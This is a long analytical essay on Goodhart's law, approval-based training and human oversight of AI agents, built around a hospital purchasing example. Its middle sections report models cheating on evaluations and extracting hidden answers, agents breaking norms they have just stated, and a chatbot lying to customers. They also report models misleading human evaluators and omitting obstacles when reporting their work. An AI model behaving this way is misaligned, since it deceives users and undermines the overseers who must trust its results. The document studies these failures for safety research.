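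The mathematical version writes an option's score as $V + X$, where $V$ is its real value and $X$ is the error in the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that searching harder does not lower the real value if the error is independent of $V$ and light-tailed (very large errors are extremely rare). This result depends heavily on independence. In one example from the paper, $V$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Options with $V$ between −1 and 1 get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options get no error. The errors average zero at every level of real value. But an excellent option always scores its real value, while a mediocre one can score far more by luck, so nearly all of the very highest scores belong to mediocre options.

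*Catastrophic Goodhart* uses this general kind of dependence to explain an earlier result from Gao and colleagues. They optimized hard against small reward models, which are learned stand-ins for a fuller judgement of quality, and found that quality eventually fell. The reward models that *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined had light-tailed errors, which should not have caused this fall if they were independent.

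Even without any such dependence, large errors can cause trouble. Most offers of gloves are worth roughly what they cost, but a large set of offers will include a few typing errors or frauds, and an agent that searches widely enough for the lowest price will end up with one of those. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful when extreme values of the real goal are more common than extreme errors, and gets worse as the errors' tail grows heavier.

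How much dependence matters is less settled. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and report that when both the goal and the discrepancy are light-tailed, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. This seems to conflict with the example of the mediocre options. The most likely explanation is that the two papers allow different kinds of dependence, and an example in which only mediocre options have errors is rather contrived.

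Premise 2 therefore describes a problem that is dangerous in some tasks and harmless in others. AlphaGo's Move 37 could not worsen any omitted effect, because there were none. A new way of arranging glove boxes on a shelf is nearly as safe. The danger is greatest when improving the score uses money, staff time or goodwill that unlisted things also depend on, especially if those things can get much worse before anyone notices. This is true of purchasing and of running a recommendation system.

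The agent's reach matters as well. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality that somebody would need to check, and that each pair of tools that interact adds another. With $T$ tools and a fraction $\alpha$ of pairs interacting, that makes at least

$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

qualities. If one pair in five interacts, ten tools produce 19 qualities and a hundred tools produce 1,090. Evaluators who can afford two checks per tool would cover everything in the small system and less than a fifth of the large one. This probably overstates the problem, because one good check can cover many interactions. Running a finished program, for instance, tests many of its parts together. But an agent that can send messages, place orders and edit records has more ways to affect things outside its specification than one that can only compare prices.

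### What capable agents do to their scores

An AI model's score can be badly misleading when the model finds routes to it that its testers did not intend. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the tasks disallowed. METR detected this at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

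METR's usual rule counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes, as someone who looked only at the results would have done, gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do.

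The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same behavior in a different kind of test. It ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI thinks training methods, including training meant to make models behave well, strongly affect this behavior. That counts against a simple reading of premise 2, in which capability alone leads to novel and unwanted strategies.

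Asking the models was little help, since they described their own behavior as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI regards successful cheating as especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, as in AI safety research, or where unintended actions could do great harm. METR's August 2026 investigation of the July attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face found that the attack seemed to come mainly from efforts to understand how an automated scorer worked (METR 2026, quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*).

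*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respect unstated expectations, much like the unwritten term about the vase. The context of each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but the task also contains a clue to a way of cheating. In one, the agent has to work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the metadata clue does not count as cheating, but trying to read or use the file does. Across ten categories of task, the nine agents' overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

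An agent can also state a norm and then break it. Claude Opus 5, whose task was to design a protein for a manager assessing its abilities, found a colleague's submitted designs. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them, then opened the file in its next action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hope that agents could use common sense to fill the gaps in their rewards, but this would require agents to act on the norms they can describe.

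Adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to submit one's own work could reduce cheating substantially, though not reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues asked agents to demonstrate chess ability with other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess algorithms. Stating the task more clearly can therefore prevent some of this behavior. But these instructions appear in the prompt, and earlier training on rewards had already shaped how the agents respond to prompts.

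None of these tests shows by itself that outcome reward caused the cheating. Phan and colleagues cite evidence that comes closer to showing this. Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to collect an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Qi and colleagues found that training in deliberately vulnerable environments produced agents that attacked outside systems in simulated tests to get higher rewards.

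Most of these cases involve altered measurements or forbidden shortcuts, not omissions like the hospital's queue. They are better evidence that optimization finds unintended strategies than that those strategies damage things nobody thought to list. Omitted effects are much harder to count, because a test can only detect what its designers thought to check. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on *CheatBench*, described an intermediate case in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. In tests on freelance jobs, an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The client gets a picture that looks right, and may not learn that there is no 3D model behind it until they ask for a view from another angle.

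Low rates of cheating are also hard to interpret. METR wrote in June that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. In December the AI security company Gray Swan launched a tracker of model behavior. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, against 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising an evaluation and more often omits known obstacles when it reports on its work. But Phan and colleagues found no less cheating in episodes where agents said they suspected a test of their honesty. The 0.8% rate may be real progress, but finding out requires examining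 how the model got its results.

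## Which methods people can judge reliably

Examining how a model got its results helps only if the examiner can tell a good method from a bad one. According to premise 3, an overseer can do this for familiar methods, and can also judge effects she never wrote into the outcome specification. The hospital's head of purchasing seems to be a good example, since she has bought gloves for years and knows what goes wrong with them. But doctors in the 1980s were also familiar with the drugs they used to treat irregular heartbeats, and a trial found that two of those drugs more than doubled the death rate.

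### Familiar, understandable and checkable

People may trust a method because they have seen its usual effects, because they understand why it should work, or because they can confirm in advance that it does what they asked. Often more than one of these reasons applies.

Suppose the hospital has always placed its largest order of dressings in the last week of the quarter. Everyone in the department knows that the price is slightly lower then and that the boxes arrive on time. Nobody knows why the price falls, and they have no way to calculate whether another week would do as well. This custom is familiar, but neither understandable nor checkable.

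Three hospitals might share a glove warehouse. The plan is understandable but not familiar, and the hospitals can't confirm the saving before they sign the lease.

Suppose an optimizer produces a delivery timetable for sixty distributors that nobody would have thought of, and nobody can explain why one lorry comes at 6:10 and another at 6:50. A short program can still confirm that every ward gets its supplies and that no two lorries need the same loading bay at once. People can therefore check the timetable even though it is unfamiliar and they don't understand it, much like a long proof that a computer has verified line by line.

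The program checks only what somebody thought to include. The timetable would pass even if the 6:10 lorry woke the patients above the loading bay, so a check can miss the same things as an outcome specification. Understanding a plan helps more, because a person who knows why it works can also ask what else it would do. That is how the head of purchasing got from the warehouse to the question about floods. But she can ask only about causes she knows of. Familiarity can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. If lorries had been arriving at 6:10 for years, the patients would already have complained about the noise.

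Familiarity is one way for a method to become evaluable, and AlphaGo's most famous move suggests that it is not the only one.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Move 37 on 10 March 2016. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that AlphaGo's creative moves in that game surprised the expert commentators. According to a quotation in a Google Arts & Culture exhibit, Move 37 went against all conventional teaching, and AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

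Experts took the move seriously anyway, including, by Filan's account, Lee Sedol. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, was unsure what to think of it at first. He said that after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the eighteen black stones already on the board. According to Filan, the commentators still did not see why it was the best move.

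That middling reaction would not have been enough to teach the move. Training on approval favours whichever option scores highest, so if a professional gives Move 37 seven out of ten and a standard move eight, the agent learns the standard move. Lindner expected a score based on one human expert's judgement to be low, because the move is so unlike what people play. He thought a team of experts who debated the move at length might have scored it well enough for an agent to learn it.

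Judging some of the openings that AI programs later introduced takes those ten or so moves of look-ahead. In Filan's explanation, a player sees such a move and thinks of an obvious reply that seems to refute it. The program answers with something the player hadn't considered. After two or three more such surprises, the player realises that the reply was weak and the opening move was better than it looked.

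Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, write that the chess champions Fischer and Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters could not see on their own, although weaker players could appreciate the idea when someone led them through it. In their simpler example, a word puzzle, few people can quickly find a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" as soon as they hear it.

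An overseer can therefore evaluate more methods than they already know, and perhaps many more if they are skilled and have time to look ahead. An agent limited to methods its overseer can evaluate could still have surprised the world's best Go players.

It is less clear how far this applies to purchasing. Looking ahead works in Go because the rules determine what each move does to the board, and a player can try out every plausible reply. When the head of purchasing looks ahead at the cancellation scheme, she has to predict the distributors' reactions herself, and she doesn't know that they rate their customers. Even after working through ten steps, she would foresee a lower bill and no sign of a problem. If the agent predicted the reactions for her, she would be relying on its honesty.

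Go also has no omitted effects, so the experts only had to judge whether Move 37 would help to win. The move is therefore good evidence that people can recognise the value of a strategy they would never have found, but no evidence that they can recognise such a strategy's side effects.

The new openings count against premise 3. According to Filan, AI programs showed that much of what players believed about openings was wrong. Players held these beliefs even though opening moves are among the most familiar in the game and every game ends with a clear result, probably because the result of a 200-move game is very weak evidence about any one of the first ten moves. Winning is also a poor guide to AlphaGo's individual moves. It won four of the five games, and modern programs rate Move 37 as correct, but Filan notes that they do not rate all of its strange moves as correct.

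### What experience can teach

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein studied experts such as fire commanders who make good decisions within seconds. They set out to find where they disagreed about expert judgement and found that they mostly agreed. In their view, people develop reliable intuitions only when their environment is regular enough that what they can observe is a good guide to what will happen, and when they have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

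Fire commanders usually meet both conditions. A building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it, and an experienced commander has been to many fires. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Practice won't help them. Even in a regular environment, hours of practice don't guarantee skill. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* concludes that the quality of practice probably matters more than the quantity, and that people need ample and accurate feedback.

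When both conditions hold, people can judge well without knowing how they do it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain their judgements. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. An outcome specification could not have included these cues, because nobody had written them down. An experienced overseer who scores proposals can use such knowledge, which is perhaps the best argument for premise 3.

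The head of purchasing meets both conditions when she judges gloves. Thin gloves tear more often, the wards complain within days, and she has seen this hundreds of times. Dressings that expire in the storeroom take longer to come to light, but their expiry dates are clear. Her judgment is much less reliable when she considers which distributor would look after the hospital in a shortage, even though choosing distributors is one of the most familiar parts of her job. Serious shortages are rare and have different causes, and she never learns how the distributors she turned down would have behaved.

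Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm. Auditors may be good at assessing accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Premise 3 can therefore be true of one effect of a method and false of another. When the head of purchasing approves an order, she may be right about the gloves but only guessing about the distributor.

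Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. Similarly, a buyer who suspects that a distributor is becoming unreliable could give it fewer orders. The distributor may then serve its better customers first, so her deliveries arrive late and seem to confirm her suspicion.

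Kahneman and Klein say that a person's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether her judgement is good, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if they have little of it. They suggest looking instead at how regular the environment is and how much chance the person has had to learn it. But they also count the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as a mark of expertise. Their account partly supports premise 5 and partly weakens it. An experienced buyer will probably notice that repeated cancellations are odd, but she is less likely to notice that her confidence in an ordinary-looking order has no basis.

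A formula might serve the overseer better where her judgement is weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical predictions. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The overseer could use a formula fitted to past deliveries to estimate how likely each distributor is to deliver late. But a formula needs a measurable target and fairly stable conditions, so it would not help with effects that nobody has measured.

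### Trust comes from earlier results

The head of purchasing gives a high score to collecting five quotes because orders placed this way have usually turned out well for her and other buyers. Approval therefore also depends on learning from results, but it uses results that people saw earlier, whereas outcome reward uses the results of the agent's own actions.

Earlier results have two advantages. They include whatever people noticed, such as torn gloves and annoyed nurses, whereas the invoices record only what was spent. Also, no agent was searching for ways to make the results look good. A buyer who tried cheap gloves ten years ago had no reason to look for the one brand that would pass every check and fall apart in use.

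Both advantages disappear if the overseer starts to learn from the agent's successes. Farquhar and colleagues say that approval must not include rewards for individual steps that somebody has worked out backwards from outcomes. But a person who reads the invoices can easily do this without meaning to. Suppose the agent cancels some orders while it is exploring, and the bill falls each time. The head of purchasing may come to believe that cancelling works and begin to score it highly. After a year it would look like a familiar method, though she would have seen only its good effects because no factory had closed yet.

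A method therefore needs a record long enough for its harms to appear. If a harm follows a method with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of using the method $n$ times without seeing the harm is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A buyer who has placed 300 orders of some kind without a particular problem can be fairly confident that the problem follows fewer than one order in a hundred, but she can't rule out that it follows one in two hundred. This assumes that she would have noticed the problem and connected it with the order, which doctors treating irregular heartbeats were unable to do.

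### A heart treatment that failed

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are a risk factor for death, and *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that they "are often treated with antiarrhythmic drugs". The reasoning for this treatment was easy to follow. If patients with many extra beats die more often, suppressing the beats should save lives.

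In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study in which 500 patients received one of four drugs or a placebo. According to the trial record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, one aim was to test whether any drug could safely reduce extra heartbeats over a year. The study was too small to show whether the drugs affected deaths.

The main trial, known as CAST, was designed to answer that question. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), it enrolled 2,309 patients with a mean age of 61. All had six or more early beats an hour and had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. The researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra beats, so the treatment appeared to work for everyone in the comparison.

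The researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The deaths had these causes:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
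| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, and tried to recruit higher-risk patients.

A doctor could hardly have noticed this. With twenty such patients on the drugs, she would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months, compared with 0.7 without them, and a death would not have stood out because all the patients had recently had heart attacks. Patients on the drugs also did not faint more often, need more pacemakers or have more repeat heart attacks that they survived. Even after the trial, the researchers did not know why the drugs had killed people. But a doctor could see quickly and clearly that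 the extra beats had gone.

The treatment was familiar, seemed understandable and passed the available check, but it still killed patients. Doctors had good feedback on patients' heartbeats but not on their survival, so their approval had the same fault as a poorly chosen outcome specification. In the hospital example, an overseer would make the same mistake by approving of a distributor because its quotes arrive promptly.

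Only a count of deaths in randomly assigned groups exposed the problem, which is a point in favour of looking at results. But an overseer who rewards methods can also use such a trial, because its results came from other people before the agent acted. CAST is therefore an argument against approving a method only because it is customary.

### How often established practice fails its test

CAST may not be an unlucky exception. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of 2,044 articles, 363 tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40.2%), the practice turned out to be no better than a lesser treatment, which Prasad and colleagues call a reversal. Another 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 did neither.

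A later study by some of the same researchers, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, examined 3,017 randomised trials. Of these, 1,644 concerned established practices, and 396 of those (about 24%) were reversals. The lower rate may partly reflect different journals, years and methods. The later study also dropped 19 apparent reversals because systematic reviews contradicted them.

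Neither figure is the share of all medical practices that don't work, because researchers are more likely to run a trial when they doubt a practice, and journals may prefer surprising results. The later study also counted a practice as established if doctors used it with any regularity outside trials, so some of these practices may have had short track records. A reversal usually means a practice was no better than something simpler, which is much less serious than what happened in CAST.

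Even so, doctors are highly trained, see many patients and want them to recover. If a quarter or more of their tested practices fail, an overseer should not assume that a long-used method is beneficial. Practitioners also resist giving up an established practice after a bad result, and they abandon it slowly.

Familiarity with a method is better evidence that it does no large, obvious harm than that it works well. If a method often did serious damage soon after people used it, and the connection was easy to see, they would probably have stopped. The head of purchasing can be confident that collecting five quotes does not regularly leave the wards without gloves, but much less confident that five quotes save more than three. The first kind of confidence matters more for premise 3, because the agent is restricted to avoid serious omitted effects. But the deaths in CAST were serious, and they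 stayed hidden because such patients often die anyway. Premise 3 is weakest for effects that are rare, delayed or easy to blame on something else.

### Familiar methods at a new scale

An agent that uses only familiar methods may still use them faster and on a larger scale than any person has. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the record that made a method trustworthy may not apply at the new speed or scale.

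A human buyer might ask five distributors for quotes on a few dozen products each month. An agent could ask all sixty distributors about all four thousand products every day, which is 240,000 requests. If each took two minutes to answer, the distributors' staff would need 8,000 hours a day. They would presumably stop replying, charge for quotes or give careless ones. The head of purchasing has often seen what happens when buyers ask for quotes, but never at a volume that changes how distributors behave.

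Rare harms also become more likely at scale. The buyer with 300 trouble-free orders could not rule out a problem that follows one order in two hundred. At that rate, an agent placing 10,000 orders of the same kind would cause the problem about fifty times.

When an agent acts quickly, people can lose the time they used to have to correct mistakes. A buyer who wants to try a cheaper glove usually sends it to one ward, waits a fortnight and stops if the nurses complain. An agent could switch every ward overnight and sign a year's contract before anyone has opened a box. Trying cheaper gloves has a good safety record largely because buyers used to do it slowly.

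Combinations are harder to spot, because each part can be familiar at its usual scale. Picking the cheapest distributor is sensible for one product. If the agent does it for every product and the same distributor is usually cheapest, the hospital ends up depending on a single company, though no single order would have looked unusual to the head of purchasing. Bulk discounts make this worse by committing the hospital for a year.

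Skilled people run into the same problem when their surroundings change. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. They know fires but have had no chance to learn how that building behaves. Lindner worries that a long series of actions could gradually lead an agent into similarly unfamiliar situations. The early steps may look somewhat strange but not terrible, and people may eventually stop understanding the situation and start to trust the numerical reward more than their own judgement.

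The size of the steps the overseer scores matters. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that each has limited impact, and with small steps some errors do little harm. A reply under their post gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might wrongly approve a click on the menu, but she would then approve going back, and the agent would only be a little inefficient. Small steps don't limit the harm from requests for quotes in the same way, because that harm comes from their number. If the head of purchasing scored the requests one at a time, she could have a good reason to approve each of the 240,000.

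She would do better to score a month's purchasing plan that shows how many requests the agent intends to make and how much it will buy from each distributor. Then she might notice that the plan is nothing like what buyers normally do. But a bigger step gives the agent more room to make a bad plan look good. A simpler precaution is to keep volume and speed near what people have tried, and to raise the limits slowly enough for people to complain if something goes wrong.

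### Judges that are themselves AI models

No person could score everything a fast agent does, so the overseer may have to rely partly on AI models. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a model can learn to judge steps without being told which steps are right. The model read a worked solution, reasoned about it, labelled each step and gave a verdict on the whole. Its reward depended only on the verdict. On a benchmark where models must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, if there is one, training on 3,200 solutions raised a small model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4-Instruct, which received only a prompt, scored 79.4.

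The explanation is much like Kahneman and Klein's account of human skill. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that checks the steps gives better verdicts and earns more reward. But while the verdicts of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved rapidly, its judgement of steps peaked early and then got worse, which anyone checking only the verdicts would have missed. Fan and colleagues suggest that it found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong without working out where.

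The method also helped less with records of agents using tools, where the best of three models improved from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a looser connection between steps and outcomes, since an agent can fail by leaving something out, without taking any clearly wrong step. A delayed harm would loosen the connection further. A judge trained on the hospital's first year of invoices would have learned that cancelling orders was a good step.

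## How people misjudge plans before seeing results

When the head of purchasing scores a proposed order, the AI is trained on her forecast as if it were the result. Premise 4 is that such forecasts miss the side effects of some novel strategies, and premise 5 is that she can tell when she has no basis for a forecast. A bad forecast does little harm if she knows it is bad and gives the proposal no extra credit. The most useful evidence therefore records both how often people were right and how confident they were.

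### Rating a shopping assistant before and after the purchase

Chatbot developers already rely on judgements made before any results are known. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, developers train a reward model to imitate their preferences, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters usually see only the conversation, so if a shopping assistant recommends a television, they judge the advice before anyone has used the television.

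Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of such an assistant. In their simulated shop, a customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. Only the assistant can see the table of features, so the customer has to ask about them. A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when an $800 product would have met the requirement scores 0.8. Liang and colleagues call this score the true utility.

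During training, a large language model played the customers and the raters. It compared conversations with one version of the assistant as soon as they ended, and conversations with the other only after learning how the purchases had turned out. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. This assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the ratings came after the outcome, satisfaction and true utility rose together, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions had 8K.

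Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the finished assistants, half with each version. The shoppers rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
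| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Liang and colleagues found that, before people knew the outcome, they were about equally happy with both assistants, although one was misleading its customers. Early ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the more honest assistant, but there was no significant correlation among those who used the other one. An assistant trained on first impressions can make a good impression without giving good advice, so the ratings stop being informative just when the developers are relying on them.

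Liang and colleagues explain the difference by where the prediction comes from. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

where $s$ is the true state of the world, such as the television's resolution, and $U(s)$ is the customer's utility in that state. The expectation on the left uses $b$, the customer's beliefs after the conversation. The one on the right uses $P$, the beliefs of a simulator that takes no account of what the assistant said. Suppose the assistant's false claim makes a customer 90% sure that the cheapest set has 8K, when the simulator puts the chance at 10%. Buying it looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the customer and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 to the simulator. The lie raises the foresight value and leaves the simulator's estimate alone, and since it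 also leads the customer to buy the wrong television, training on hindsight discourages it. The simulator may have mistaken beliefs about televisions, but the assistant gains nothing by adding to them.

This is a hard test of foresight because the customers had no source of information except the assistant they were rating, whereas the head of purchasing can call a distributor or open a box of gloves. Hindsight is also unusually easy here, since a television's resolution is visible on the first day, everyone knows to look for it, and the true utility covers everything the customer asked for. In general, hindsight reveals only the effects that someone includes in it. A simulation of the hospital's year would show lower bills and no trouble with infusion tubing, unless whoever built it already knew that distributors rate their customers. Liang and colleagues expect that long processes with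 many stages will need something better than a simple simulated outcome.

### The price of waiting for results

Although foresight is this easy to mislead, Farquhar and colleagues rule out waiting for the results before scoring a method. Suppose the head of purchasing waits for February's invoices before she scores January's cancellations. The agent's February orders help to determine those invoices, so the January cancellations earn credit for whatever they made possible in February. Training each action only on its own score gives no protection against schemes that take several steps, because the score includes the later results. Farquhar and colleagues find that such reward hacks can return when approval depends on outcomes, as in their experiment that based approval on simulated continuations.

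The two papers deal with different failures. The lying assistant does all its damage within one conversation, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. They aim to stop an early action from spoiling the evaluation of a later one. The assistant in the simulated shop could not do this, because it could not change a television's resolution or hide it from the buyer afterwards. By contrast, a purchasing agent that can write to the delivery log can change what the overseer will see when she looks back.

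Looking at results is therefore safest when the agent can influence them only by doing good work. For example, the hospital could send a sample of the gloves to a laboratory that the agent has no contact with. Looking at results is most dangerous when the agent produces the evidence. Many tasks fall between these cases. In those tasks, an overseer who scores methods in advance accepts some of the problem Liang and colleagues describe to avoid some of the problem Farquhar and colleagues describe.

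### Training against the evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model on rewards that imitate human approval affects the people who evaluate its work. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators, who could run tests on it, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators were experienced readers and programmers and earned more for correct decisions.

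Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators' judgement got worse:

| Task and source of training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judge trained on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, judge trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
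| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the worst case, the evaluators did worse than chance, since someone guessing between two answers would be wrong about half the time. They made an effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs written after training than on the earlier ones. But the trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators towards writing quick tests, and its faulty programs passed the three to five tests they wrote.

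The evaluators also stated how confident they were. On the questions, they accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained, which premise 5 rules out. On the programs, the increase was mainly in wrong answers accepted with 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know that bugs are easy to miss in hard problems. Wen and colleagues advise caution about these confidence ratings, because their payments discouraged evaluators from admitting that they were unsure.

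Later work has considerably weakened the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward model for the questions never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only a fragment, which in about 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough to settle the answer. Since the model could not learn to answer correctly, it is unsurprising that it learned to give answers that sounded right. Roughly a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that any realistic evaluation involves limited information, but their paper doesn't mention these limits.

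Chandna and colleagues repaired the general-preferences set-up, one of the three, and switched to a newer model with room for the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of falling while the training reward rose. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, it learned very little, but the reward hacking did not return, so the original result also depended on something besides the missing text. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

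Wen and colleagues' error rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary chatbot training, but they may be a better guide to the situation in premise 4. A reward model that never saw the passage resembles an overseer who has to score a strategy without the facts that would show whether it is sound. Under those conditions, training can improve only how the strategy looks. The repaired experiment is encouraging because being right was the easier way to get approval when the judge had the facts and the model was able to be right.

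### Noticing the limits of one's own understanding

Premise 5 requires only that the overseer notice when she can't follow a strategy. The best-known evidence against people's ability to do this is the "illusion of explanatory depth", which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, then to write out, step by step, how each one works. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. They found the illusion much stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts or procedures.

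The head of purchasing could be under the same illusion about bulk discounts. She uses them every month and feels that she understands them, but she might struggle to explain why a distributor offers 12% at one volume and 15% at another. The experiments do not show how people respond to a strategy as odd as repeated cancellations, because zips are familiar and nobody was trying to make them look simpler than they are. But the experiments do suggest, as a precaution, having an overseer write down how a plan will save money before she scores it, since she is then likely to notice what she doesn't understand.

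The precaution is weaker if the agent supplies the explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations, in which people discussed a British policy question or a charity donation with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement. Prior knowledge of the topic reduced the AI's advantage over human persuaders only modestly.

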